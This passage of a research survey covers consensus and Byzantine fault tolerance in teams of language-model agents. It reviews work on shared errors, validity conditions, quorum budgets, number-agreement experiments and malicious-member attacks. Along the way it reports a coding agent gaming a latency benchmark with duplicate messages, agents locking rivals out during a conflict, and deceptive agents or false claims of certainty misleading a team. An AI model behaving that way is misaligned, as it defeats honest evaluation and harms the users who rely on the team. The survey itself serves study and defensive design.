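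Shared errors limit how much a team gains by adding models. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, model true-or-false questions in which each model's chance of a mistake depends partly on a difficulty that all the models share and partly on its own luck. If every model has accuracy α and the correlation between their hidden scores is ρ, even the best way of combining infinitely many models has an error rate of

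> Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model is right 80 percent of the time and ρ is 0.5, the error rate never falls below about 12 percent. With independent errors it would fall to zero. Real models aren't all equally accurate or equally correlated, so the formula is better as an explanation of why the gains run out than as a forecast for a particular team.

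A simpler calculation gives the number of independent votes that a group is worth. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses the standard formula for the variance of an average, which implies that N voters whose correctness has an average correlation of ρ are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites Kohli (2026), who found that nine leading models acting as judges carried only about two votes' worth of independent information. Under the formula, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44.

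Voting can even do harm. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, cited by He and Yu, found that polling models about what is true sometimes did no better than asking once, and could amplify misconceptions the models shared. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this harm for questions that most versions get wrong.

### What diversity buys

Gorbett and colleagues measured how much a team gains by pairing models from different families. They tested 15 models from five families on five sets of true and false claims, and counted how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both do so is

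> p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The main comparison used probes, small classifiers that evaluate a claim from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint mistakes fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent of false claims. With another type, joint mistakes rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent, even though the correlation fell.

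The formula shows why accuracy can matter more than low correlation. Suppose two models each accept 10 percent of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 4.2 percent of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3 percent, while halving each model's error rate instead reduces it to 2 percent. A team that replaces a good model with a weaker one from another company may therefore lose more from the lower accuracy than it gains from the lower correlation.

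Choosing models for what they add to the group seems more promising than choosing them by brand. Turkmen and colleagues picked models one at a time, each time taking the one whose answers gave the most new information about the correct answers. On two sets of exam questions and one of film reviews, this consistently beat the other selection methods they tried, including picking the most accurate models. But it requires questions with known answers that resemble the ones the team will face.

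Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared mistakes without knowing the correct answers. They asked each model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must have made a mistake together. In their tests of written answers, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could prove that at least 11 percent were. The check misses any case where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so a low count doesn't show that a pair is safe.

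The relevant measure for a Byzantine protocol is how often more than f members fail on the same input. The average correlation between pairs doesn't determine this, because the same average can come from many inputs on which a few members fail together or from a few inputs on which every member fails. He and Yu therefore propose measuring how many agents endorse the same bad action in the worst cases, and using that count to set the number of approvals a decision needs.

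Tests can establish only modest limits on how often such failures happen. By Littlewood and colleagues' figures, a system must pass about 4,600 realistic tests without a failure to give 99 percent confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand uses, and about 46,000 for once in ten thousand. Aircraft software is held to about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at that level. If they are right, nobody can check the independence assumption behind the multiplication that made seven agents look so much safer than four.

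## Who counts as faulty when correct behavior is not specified?

Knight and Leveson could count their programs' failures because every radar input had one right answer. Many of the tasks that people give language-model agents have several right answers, or one that is hard to check. Three tasks show the difference:

| Task | Can honest agents give different answers? | Can the others tell when an answer is wrong? |
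|---|---|---|
| Updating an account balance | No | Yes, by comparing answers |
| Choosing a travel plan | Yes, and several may be fine | Yes, by checking each plan against the traveler's needs |
| Judging whether a code change is safe | Yes, but they can't all be right | Often not until something breaks |

### Updating a balance

Cachin, Schubert and Vukolić (2016), in *Non-determinism in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Replication*, define a member with a Byzantine fault as one that may deviate arbitrarily from its specification. In state machine replication, the specification is the deterministic program that every copy runs:

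> execute(state, operation) → (new state, response)

Non-faulty copies always give the same response, so comparing responses reveals a wrong one. Suppose four copies, A to D, each hold a balance of 100, and the team agrees to add 20 and then double the result. A, B and C report 240, but D reports 220 because it doubled first. If at most one copy is faulty, the team can tell that it is D without knowing the right answer in advance or examining D's reasoning.

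Zhao observes in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance for Nondeterministic Applications* that all practical applications contain some nondeterminism. Two honest copies of a program may draw different random numbers or run parallel tasks in a different order. An honest copy can then look faulty, a client may never receive enough matching answers, and the copies' data can diverge.

Cachin and colleagues describe two main remedies. In the first, a protocol called Sieve, the copies run each operation provisionally and compare the results. If only a few copies differ, Sieve discards their results, and if too many differ, it drops the operation. This suits programs whose copies nearly always give the same answer. Sieve would drop almost everything done by language-model agents that write free text, because their answers nearly always differ. In the second remedy, a leader makes all the arbitrary choices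 and the other copies check them before using them, as PBFT's replicas do with the primary's proposed time. This works only if the other copies can check the leader's choices.

### Choosing a travel plan

Suppose agents A, B, C and D are planning a trip to a conference. A proposes a train, B a morning flight and C an overnight bus, and all three would arrive on time. D, which is faulty, proposes a flight that lands after the conference has started. All four answers differ, so comparing them doesn't show that D's is the bad one.

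The team needs a validity condition that rules out D's plan. Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *On the Validity of Consensus*, treat a validity condition as a rule that lists the acceptable decisions for every possible set of honest proposals. They discuss several that other researchers have used:

| Condition | What it requires | Effect on the travel team |
|---|---|---|
| Weak validity | If nobody is faulty and everyone proposes the same plan, the team adopts it | None, because the proposals differ |
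| Strong validity, the usual form | If all the honest agents propose the same plan, the team adopts it | None, because the proposals differ |
| Correct-proposal validity | The team adopts a plan that an honest agent proposed | Rules out D's plan |
| Median validity | The team's value is close to the median of the honest proposals | None, because travel plans have no median |
| External validity | The team's plan passes an outside test | Rules out D's plan if the test includes arriving on time |

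This team can't guarantee correct-proposal validity if messages may be delayed. Suppose the agents have received three different plans from A, B and C and nothing from D. They can't wait forever, because D may have crashed. But D may also be honest and slow, in which case one of the other three could be faulty, and whichever plan the team picks might be the faulty agent's. If there were only two possible plans, at least two of the three proposals would match. At least one of those would come from an honest agent, so the team could safely adopt the plan they share.

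Civit and colleagues prove a general version of this for deterministic protocols on partially synchronous networks. If n is more than 3f, a team can achieve a validity condition if and only if the agents can compute an acceptable decision from any n − f proposals they might receive. The decision must be acceptable whichever f agents are faulty and whatever the silent agents would have proposed. One algorithm works for every achievable condition. The agents first agree on a list of n − f proposals and who made each one, then all apply the same rule to the list.

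If n is at most 3f, only trivial validity conditions are achievable. A condition is trivial if some decision, such as canceling the trip, is acceptable whatever the honest agents propose. A team therefore can't get around the one-third limit by settling for a weaker but still useful form of validity. For every nontrivial condition, the number of messages the honest agents must send in the worst case also grows at least with the square of f. With f = 100, they send more than 2,500 messages in at least one possible run.

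These results don't cover external validity, but it is the most natural condition for the travel team. The agents could accept only plans with an arrival time of nine o'clock or earlier and a cost under $400. Any plan that meets both requirements is then acceptable, including one from D, so it doesn't matter whether D is honest.

For this to work, Cachin and colleagues require that all honest agents get the same result from the test once they have seen the same earlier decisions. Fares change, so A might find a ticket for $390 and B might find it for $410 a minute later. For such cases, Cachin and colleagues define a weaker form of external validity, which guarantees only that at least one honest agent found the plan acceptable at some point before the team adopted it. That may be enough for a train ticket, but it is much less reassuring if the test is a language model's opinion about whether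 a code change is safe.

### An honest quorum can be wrong

He and Yu give an example of a change that a whole team could wrongly approve. Someone proposes giving an account that installs software write access to a live system it could previously only read. Several agents review the same request and the same evidence. They all follow the voting protocol, sign their votes, reply on time and never equivocate. A quorum approves the change, even though it breaks a rule meant to keep the live system isolated.

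He and Yu call this the *Honest Quorum Problem*. They too call an agent "honest" if it follows the protocol. Agreement and termination hold, and f may be zero.

If nothing limits the agents' mistakes, no way of counting votes can reliably separate safe changes from dangerous ones. Agents could cast the same signed votes for a dangerous change as they would to approve a safe one, and a rule based only on the votes would approve both. According to He and Yu, the team needs something more, such as a trusted checker, independent evidence that the change is safe, or a limit on how many honest agents will make the same mistake.

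They develop the last of these by adding two budgets to f:

- **e** is the largest number of honest agents that will wrongly approve the same bad action.
- **u** is the largest number of honest agents that will fail to support a good action, because they reject it, abstain, time out or send an unusable reply.

If an action needs q approvals, the team should choose q to meet three conditions:

| Condition | Purpose | Why it works |
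|---|---|---|
| q > f + e | No bad action passes | A bad action gets at most f + e approvals |
| 2q − n > f | No two conflicting actions both pass | Any two groups of q agents share an honest one, which won't approve both |
| q ≤ n − f − u | Good actions can pass | At least n − f − u honest agents will approve, even if every faulty agent refuses |

For a team of ten, these conditions allow the following:

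| Faulty agents (f) | Approvals required (q) | Wrong approvals tolerated (e) | Missing approvals tolerated (u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

If a team protects itself against three faulty agents and all three refuse to vote, a single honest agent that times out can block a good change. With one faulty agent and seven approvals required, a bad change fails even if the faulty agent and five honest agents approve it. For a given number of faulty agents, requiring one more approval lets the team tolerate one more wrong approval but one fewer missing approval.

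Six bad votes out of ten exceeds the classical limit of three. That limit assumes that every bad voter might equivocate, but these five honest agents are mistaken and tell everyone the same thing. They can help a bad change pass, but they can't make the team approve two conflicting changes. If the team counted them as Byzantine, f + e could be at most 3.

### Can anyone measure the budgets?

The three conditions follow from counting, so they are sound if e and u are right. Finding e and u is harder. Both are statistical limits, which the agents may exceed with a small probability that the designer chooses. He and Yu propose testing a team on tasks with known answers, counting the wrong and missing approvals, and using a cautious upper estimate of each.

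The paper does not test this. It gives only a worked example with invented figures for seven agents, one of them possibly faulty. Seven copies of one model have e = 5 and u = 2, and no value of q works. Agents from three model families have e = 2 and u = 1, and the team can operate if it requires exactly five approvals. It is unclear whether real diversity would reduce e this much, since models from different companies often share errors.

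Rare mistakes are as hard to measure here as in any other software. Showing that a team exceeds its budget on fewer than one in a million bad changes would take millions of tests. He and Yu themselves warn that a few hundred examples can't support such a claim.

The estimates would also go out of date quickly. He and Yu suggest that they expire after about 30 days, or as soon as anyone changes a model or its tools. A company that sells access to a model may update it without telling customers. Attackers also don't choose tasks at random. Even if a team wrongly approves only one change in a million, an attacker who finds that change can submit it.

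He and Yu want test tasks whose right answers are well established, preferably by a program that can check them. But a team has little need to vote on an answer that a program can check. The budgets matter most for questions that only judgment can settle, and reliable answers to those questions are the hardest to collect.

The budgets therefore seem more useful for comparing possible teams on routine, repetitive decisions than for guaranteeing that a team will never approve a disaster. He and Yu both work at OpenKedge.io and present the paper as part of a research program that also proposes systems for certifying and controlling agents' actions. They have an interest in showing that such systems are needed. Anyone can check the counting, but this interest is a reason to want independent measurements of e and u.

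### What if a program can check the answer?

One response to the Honest Quorum Problem is to let agents act together only when a program can check the result. Suppose A submits a code change with a formal proof that the installer account can never write to the live system. B, C and D can each run a proof checker and get the same answer. They don't have to trust A's judgment or each other's, and it doesn't matter if all four share the same blind spots.

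He and Yu accept that a deterministic checker would solve the problem for the property it checks, but somebody has to state that property correctly and build a sound checker. A later section describes DeepMind agents that satisfied a weak proof checker.

Consensus protocols are a good test of this approach, because their designers specify correct behavior far more precisely than most programmers do. In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent notes on 22 consensus papers, a framework for building protocols, and tools for writing proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. In about 24 hours, at an estimated cost of $199, the agent designed, built and verified a new protocol for state machine replication that tolerates crashes but not Byzantine faults. The protocol was 12 percent faster on average than the best alternative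 when half of the requests were writes, and 33 percent faster when 5 percent were.

The specification was *linearizability*. It requires the responses that clients receive to be consistent with a single copy running their requests one at a time. In that order, each request must come after all requests that finished before it began. To verify a protocol, the agent described in Lean how each replica reacts to messages and timeouts, then tried to prove that every possible run is linearizable. When a proof got stuck, the agent could look for a run that was not linearizable.

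This uncovered four previously unreported flaws in two published protocols that also tolerate only crashes. Two were in EPaxos Revisited, from 2021, where a shortcut could make replicas run conflicting commands in opposite orders. The other two were in Bodega, from 2026:

- **Inconsistent reads:** Suppose a client stores the number 7 where there was no value before. All the replicas accept this, but their replies to the leader are delayed. One replica has heard enough from the others to tell a reader that the value is 7. A second reader then asks the leader, which replies that there is no value.
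- **Repeated writes:** Suppose a client sets x to 1 but the confirmation is late. Another client reads 1 and changes x to 2. The first client's software then tries again under a new request number, so the replicas treat this as a new request and set x back to 1.

In the second case, the replicas agree on which requests to run and in what order. Every replica follows its program, so none is faulty, but the result is still wrong. A guarantee that holds for up to f faulty replicas doesn't help if the protocol is wrong even when none are faulty.

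Formal specification made it possible to identify exactly what was wrong and when. For example, Burgelin and colleagues proved that Bodega is linearizable when the shortcut behind the inconsistent reads is turned off, and found a counterexample when it is turned on. Testing could have missed this violation because it occurs only if certain messages are late.

Lean checks a description of the protocol, so a human expert still has to confirm that the description matches the protocol and the code. The proofs also cover only safety, so a protocol that passed could still get stuck. The researchers used a definition of linearizability that other computer scientists had corrected in 2021, 31 years after the original.

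The agent's second goal was low latency on a benchmark, and it found a way to score well without improving the protocol. The benchmark gave each message its own random delay, so the agent sent every request twice to the same destination and used whichever copy arrived first. On a real network, two messages sent together would usually have almost the same delay. The new protocol had also inherited one of Bodega's flaws. Burgelin and colleagues reviewed the agent's work themselves and removed both problems before the final tests.

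## Do language-model agents reach agreement when asked to?

In two experiments from 2026, language-model agents often failed to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50, even when no attackers were present. Every number was equally good, so they couldn't pick a wrong one, and the honest agents had instructions to agree.

### Picking a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents running the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model. Each honest agent started with a random number. In every round, each agent sent everyone a number and a short explanation, then voted to stop or continue. A run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counted as *valid consensus* if it ended by vote, the honest agents all had the same number, and one of them had started with it.

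Only 41.6 percent of the 600 runs without attackers ended in valid consensus. The larger model did far better than the smaller one, and small groups did better than large ones:

| Runs without attackers | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model | 15.8% |
| 14-billion-parameter model | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |
| Larger model, warned that attackers might be present | 59.1% |
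| Larger model, not warned | 75.4% |

The last two rows suggest that a warning alone makes agreement harder. Agents without a warning also took about half as long to agree. Berdoz and colleagues say these agents' instructions don't mention attackers, but the published prompt tells the agents that everyone is honest and adds "trust them!" The experiment therefore compares a warning with reassurance, and doesn't show what agents would do if the prompt mentioned neither attackers nor honesty.

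The warned agents also had a harder decision. The reassured agents had to vote to stop when all the numbers matched, while the warned agents had to judge whether the honest agents' numbers matched without knowing who was honest.

Other experiments have found that a few words in the instructions can disrupt a group. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), four agents played a game that gave the highest payoff if all four cooperated. When the agents were told that they could see only their two neighbors' messages, all four cooperated in 5 percent of rounds. When they were under the same restriction but weren't told about it, all four cooperated in every round. However, the second set of instructions also left out the number of players, so the agents may not have realized there was a fourth.

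Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, asked groups of newer open-weight models to elect a leader or vote members out. The groups succeeded 96 percent of the time when the agents didn't know which models the others were running, and 81 percent of the time when they did. Agents with the same model label tended to side with each other, even when the labels were false.

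### Adding attackers

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four attackers to groups of eight honest agents running the larger model. The rate of valid consensus "quickly collapses", and even one attacker did serious damage. Most failed groups ran out of time and few stopped with a bad result, so in classical terms they lost liveness much more often than safety.

This is partly because the attackers were told to keep the honest agents from agreeing, and they won if time ran out. They had no reason to steer the group toward a particular number, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the agents would resist an attacker who tried to.

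The rule for stopping also made it easier to stall. It counted the votes of all the agents, including attackers, whose instructions said that voting to continue was usually best. If no attacker votes to stop, the honest agents need nearly all their own votes:

| Attackers | Agents in total | Votes needed to stop | Honest agents that can hold out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
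| 2 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

With three or four attackers, a single honest agent that keeps voting to continue can block the decision, even if all eight have the same number. But one attacker doesn't change the number of votes needed, so the voting rule can't explain the damage one attacker did. The instructions may be part of the reason. They told the warned agents that "ALL agents must propose the SAME value" to win, although a later line required this only of the honest ones. An agent that took the first line literally would never vote to stop while an attacker disagreed.

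The classical one-third limit doesn't explain the failures either. It applies when attackers can send different messages to different agents, but these attackers had to send everyone the same message, so every agent saw the same list of numbers. If the honest agents had all adopted the median of the first list, they would have agreed immediately, however many attackers there were.

No rule could have guaranteed *valid* consensus, though. If nine agents propose nine different numbers and one of those agents is an attacker, whichever number the group picks might be the attacker's.

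### Agreement without a vote

Anand and Pappas removed the vote and ran their game for a fixed number of rounds. The group succeeded if all 15 honest agents had the same number at the end, regardless of where it came from. The agents ran a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and saw only the numbers from the previous round, without explanations. These agents also often failed to agree, so a reluctance to vote can't be the whole problem.

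The researchers varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. They also tested the filter described earlier, which removes the highest and lowest proposals before the honest agents see them. The table shows how many trials out of ten ended in agreement:

| Temperature | No attackers | Two attackers | Two attackers, filtered | Four attackers | Four attackers, filtered |
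|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 |

Less randomness seems to help against attackers, but ten trials are too few to measure the effect precisely. In other sets of trials at temperature 0.5, unfiltered groups with two attackers agreed up to seven times out of ten.

With six attackers, the unfiltered agents never agreed in 30 trials, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. Six attackers among 21 agents is within the classical limit, but staying within that limit guarantees agreement only for agents running a suitable algorithm.

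Anand and Pappas also tested the filter with too high an estimate of the number of attackers. They set f to 6, so it removed six numbers from each end, when there were really four attackers or fewer:

| Agreement in ten trials | No attackers | Two attackers | Four attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Filter with f = 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The filter helped even with 15 honest agents and no attackers. It left each agent with only two or three numbers from the middle of the list. These were close together, so the agents could easily follow their instructions to move toward the bulk of the proposals.

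An estimate that is much too high could still prevent agreement. The four averaging agents in the earlier example split permanently with f = 2, which requires at least five agents even if attackers can't equivocate. By the same formula, f = 6 requires 13 agents, and this group had at least 15, so the experiment didn't test an estimate that was too high for the size of the group. It also didn't test an estimate that was too low.

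### A sparser network

Anand and Pappas also tried a network in which some pairs of agents had no link. They checked every division of the agents and confirmed that trimming and averaging would work with up to four attackers, but not with five. Without this filter, the agents already agreed most of the time with up to four attackers, so the filter added little.

The researchers suggest that the filter helps less when a network is already robust. That is hard to reconcile with their other results, because the unfiltered agents did poorly in a fully connected network, which is the most robust kind.

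Another possibility is that small models have trouble reading long lists. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and García, 2024) found that groups stop reaching consensus above a certain size, about 50 agents for one 70-billion-parameter Llama model. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) traces this limit to how models perceive their peers' opinions. A model recognizes a strong majority in a group of any size, but is more likely to miss a slight one when the list of opinions is long. An agent with fewer neighbors or a filter has a shorter list to read, which would explain both results, although neither experiment tested this.

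### Why the theorems don't cover the filtered agents

The convergence proofs for trimming assume that each agent takes a weighted average of the numbers left after trimming, which guarantees that the range of the honest agents' numbers shrinks. In Anand and Pappas's experiment, a language model chose the next number instead. It could ignore the remaining numbers, pick one of them, or propose a number outside their range.

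*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured how often models depart from averaging. Each of eight open-weight models, with up to 9 billion parameters, received its own earlier confidence in a claim and a peer's confidence, then gave a new figure. Depending on the model, 22 to 68 percent of the new figures fell outside the range between the two earlier ones. When the model and its peer clearly disagreed, 5 to 24 percent of the updates moved away from the peer. In groups of 12 agents, the gap between the most extreme opinions widened in 6 to 26 percent of rounds, which can't happen with averaging.

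These rates may be too high for the number game. Many of the claims could be checked against facts, such as the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory, so a model's own knowledge could move it away from both figures. Models have less reason to prefer one arbitrary number to another. But the results show that we can't safely assume that models will average.

The experiment also differs from the theorem in using whole numbers, and rounding can prevent agreement. Suppose one agent is at 10 and another at 11, and each gives its own number a weight of 0.6. Their averages are 10.4 and 10.6, which round back to 10 and 11, so they never agree.

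The filter's near-perfect record also depends on the attackers' instructions to propose numbers near 0 or 50. Anand and Pappas warned that more moderate proposals could get past it.

For example, suppose eight honest agents are at 24, seven are at 26, and four attackers propose 26. The filter removes four 24s and four 26s, which leaves four 24s and seven 26s, so 26 is now the more common number even though more honest agents chose 24. If only some of the honest agents switch to 26, the attackers can propose 24 in the next round. Agents that averaged the remaining numbers would still move closer together, but language models that picked one of the two might keep switching.

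Attackers could also use moderate proposals to choose the result. If they persuaded every honest agent to adopt 26, this would count as a success in the experiment.

### Do stronger models do better?

Both experiments used small models that had little room to reason. Stronger models agree much more reliably when no agent is trying to stop them. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to settle on either 0 or 1 by exchanging messages with their neighbors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, while Llama 4 Scout succeeded 67 percent of the time. Agreement was harder in larger groups. Gemini 2.0 Flash did well in small groups, but its success rate fell to near zero with 100 agents.

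In this and four other coordination tasks, the agents sometimes agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out. In other cases, each agent assumed a strategy without telling its neighbors. A written protocol would solve this problem by giving every agent the same strategy from the start.

More recent models still don't always converge when they aren't told to agree. Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, gave groups of four agents running versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 a staffing problem and told each agent one private fact about it. After ten rounds, 92.9 percent of groups had nearly matching estimates when the agents could explain their numbers, compared with 8.8 percent when they could send only the numbers. Adding a fixed sentence with no facts in it didn't help. The explanations probably worked because they passed on the private facts, which agents picking an arbitrary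 number don't have.

Models also differ in how they respond to other agents. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) changed one neighbor's stated opinion and measured how far an agent's opinion moved. Claude Opus 4.8 moved by 15 percent of the change and DeepSeek V4 Pro by 43 percent. But when six agents discussed a question in writing, the Claude agents' opinions ended up close together and the DeepSeek agents' opinions stayed far apart. A designer therefore can't use how easily one neighbor sways an agent to predict how well a group will converge.

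The newest models can sometimes reach agreement even when their instructions conflict. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of a model each had orders to rewrite the same software in a different programming language and didn't initially know about the others. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, though in some of those runs one agent first locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

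None of these newer studies tested whether frontier models can agree on a number while attackers try to stop them. Such models might well use the median, which would defeat attackers that must send everyone the same message. A harder test would use equally capable attackers that know about any filter, propose moderate numbers and can send different messages to different agents.

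## How well do language-model teams withstand a malicious member on real tasks?

In the number games, no number was wrong, so most attackers could only try to stop the others from agreeing. On a math problem or a coding task, an attacker can also lead the whole team to agree on a wrong answer. Researchers usually measure this harm by how far the team's accuracy falls.

### One bad member

The first studies of this kind date from 2024 and used models that are long outdated, so their exact figures are mostly of historical interest. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or altered its messages on the way to the other agents. The teams wrote code, solved math problems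 with hidden traps, translated sentences and judged which of two chatbot answers was better.

Performance fell by 23.7 percent in teams organized as a chain, where each agent passes its work to the next. It fell by 10.5 percent in teams of equals and by 5.5 percent in hierarchical teams, where a higher-level agent sees several versions of the work and can notice that one is wrong. The size of the hierarchical teams' advantage is uncertain, because two of the four non-hierarchical systems did only the coding task, where performance fell most, and because the paper's conclusion reports larger losses of 9.2 and 12.1 percent for hierarchical teams.

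Coding performance fell by 22.6 percent on average, compared with 4.7 percent for translation, because one wrong line can break a program. In one case, an agent accepted code that still contained a bug because a comment said the bug had been corrected. In one chain of three agents, rewriting the coder's instructions cut the share of correct programs from 76.2 to 43.3 percent. Huang and colleagues then told every agent to challenge the work it received and added an inspector to correct messages, which brought the share back to 75.0 percent. This defense assumes that the inspector is trustworthy.

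Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, studied an attacker that argues openly for a wrong answer. Three agents answered multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law, then read each other's reasoning and revised their answers twice. Between the first and last rounds, the majority vote's accuracy fell by 20 to 30 percentage points with GPT-3.5. With GPT-4o, it fell by at most 6 points, and it rose on two of the four tests. The attacker's vote already counted in the first round, so these changes come only from the debate.

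More debate didn't help, because agents that had switched to the wrong answer didn't switch back. Warning the agents about a possible attacker helped most of the models.

### When the last agent can't check

*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tested a "mixture of agents" of seven models. Three models answer a question, three more read those answers and write new ones, and a final model combines the new answers into one.

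On AlpacaEval, a test of general chatbot questions, a judge model compared the team's answers with those of an earlier GPT-4 model. The team's win rate, adjusted for answer length, was 49.2 percent. Making one model in the second layer deceptive reduced it to 37.9 percent, so the team did about the same as the final model alone, which scored 38.1 percent.

The damage was greater on QuALITY, a reading test in which the final model was not given the passage and relied on the other models' messages. In the worst case, where each of the other models had only part of the passage, one deceptive model cut accuracy from 92.8 to 44.3 percent. The final model scored 37.9 percent without the passage or any messages. When the other models all had the whole passage, one deceptive model did much less harm, cutting accuracy from 97.4 to 87.8 percent when the final model was a 70-billion-parameter Llama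 model.

Wolf and colleagues recovered much of the loss by sorting the answers into two groups by similarity, discarding the smaller group, and passing the rest to the final model. This raised accuracy on the reading test from 44 to 82 percent and fully restored the win rate on AlpacaEval. The method depends on the deceptive answers being in the minority and looking different from the honest ones.

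### Six malicious members out of seven?

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that teams of seven language-model agents can work well with six malicious members. The classical limit for seven members is two. Their method gives more influence to more confident agents:

1. Each agent answers the question, and the system obtains a confidence score between 0 and 1 for the answer.
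2. An agent adopts a neighbor's answer if the neighbor's confidence is higher than its own.
3. The team chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters matters only if there is a tie.

The score can come from the agent's own statement or from a probe of the model's internal activity.

The "malicious" members in Zheng and colleagues' experiments weren't trying to mislead anyone. In the tests of stated confidence, the honest agent ran GPT-4o-mini and the six malicious ones ran GPT-3.5, a weaker model. The researchers used only ten questions per task, which they chose because stronger models tended to get them right and weaker ones tended to get them wrong.

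Even so, the weaker agents often answered correctly. In the fully connected team, 70 percent of the first answers to the math questions were right. Even if the GPT-4o-mini agent was always right, the six "malicious" agents must have been right at least 65 percent of the time. The method raised the agents' accuracy to 90 percent, but most of their answers were correct before it was applied.

The probe had a harder test, since only one of the seven agents started with the right answer. In the fully connected team, all seven ended up with it. The probe is an impressive way to find mistakes by cooperative models, but it needs to read every member's internal activity, and an attacker that controls its own computer could supply false readings. Using stated confidence, the fully connected team improved only from 25.7 to 30.0 percent on XSTest, which tests whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests.

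These results don't contradict the one-third limit, which applies to the worst possible attack. The faulty agents here were weak but were trying to do the task well. Also, when six of seven agents are faulty, the one honest agent has no other honest agent to disagree with, so it can satisfy all three classical requirements by ignoring the rest.

More importantly, these agents could work out the answers themselves. If every honest agent can solve a math problem, they will all agree without exchanging messages, however many liars there are. A lieutenant has to rely on messages because he can't deduce what order the commander gave someone else, just as A can't deduce which plan C prefers. The final model in Wolf and colleagues' reading test was closer to the lieutenant's position, and one liar was enough to mislead it.

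### An attacker that claims to be certain

A method that trusts stated confidence has an obvious weakness, because an attacker can always claim to be certain. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested this with attackers that reported a confidence of 1.0 and sent answers a weak model had given to unrelated questions. They compared Zheng and colleagues' method with their own, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which each agent judges the answers it receives:

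1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1. To do this, it solves the problem again and compares the results.
2. It sends its answer to its neighbors.
3. It scores each neighbor's answer in the same way, ignoring any confidence the neighbor claims.
4. It looks at the answers that scored lower than its own and discards the f lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than f.
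5. It reads the remaining answers with their scores, then writes a new answer or keeps its old one.
6. It scores its new answer and repeats steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds, which was six in the experiments.

This adapts the averaging filter, but SAC discards answers only at the bottom, since a high score is no reason for suspicion.

The table shows the average accuracy of all seven agents in fully connected teams. In the first two rows, the team had four strong agents, two weak ones and one attacker. In the last row, it had four strong agents and three attackers.

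| Test | Strong model | Weak model | Confidence weighting, before and after | SAC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| 100 math problems | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5 | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| HMMT-25, a math competition | GPT-5.6 | None | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% |

These averages include the attackers' wrong answers. On the commonsense questions, the honest agents' accuracy stayed at about 81 percent with SAC but fell to about 17 percent with confidence weighting, where one false claim of certainty led nearly the whole team to adopt bad answers. Confidence weighting did less badly when the network had fewer links, ending at 37.1 percent, probably because fewer agents heard the attacker directly.

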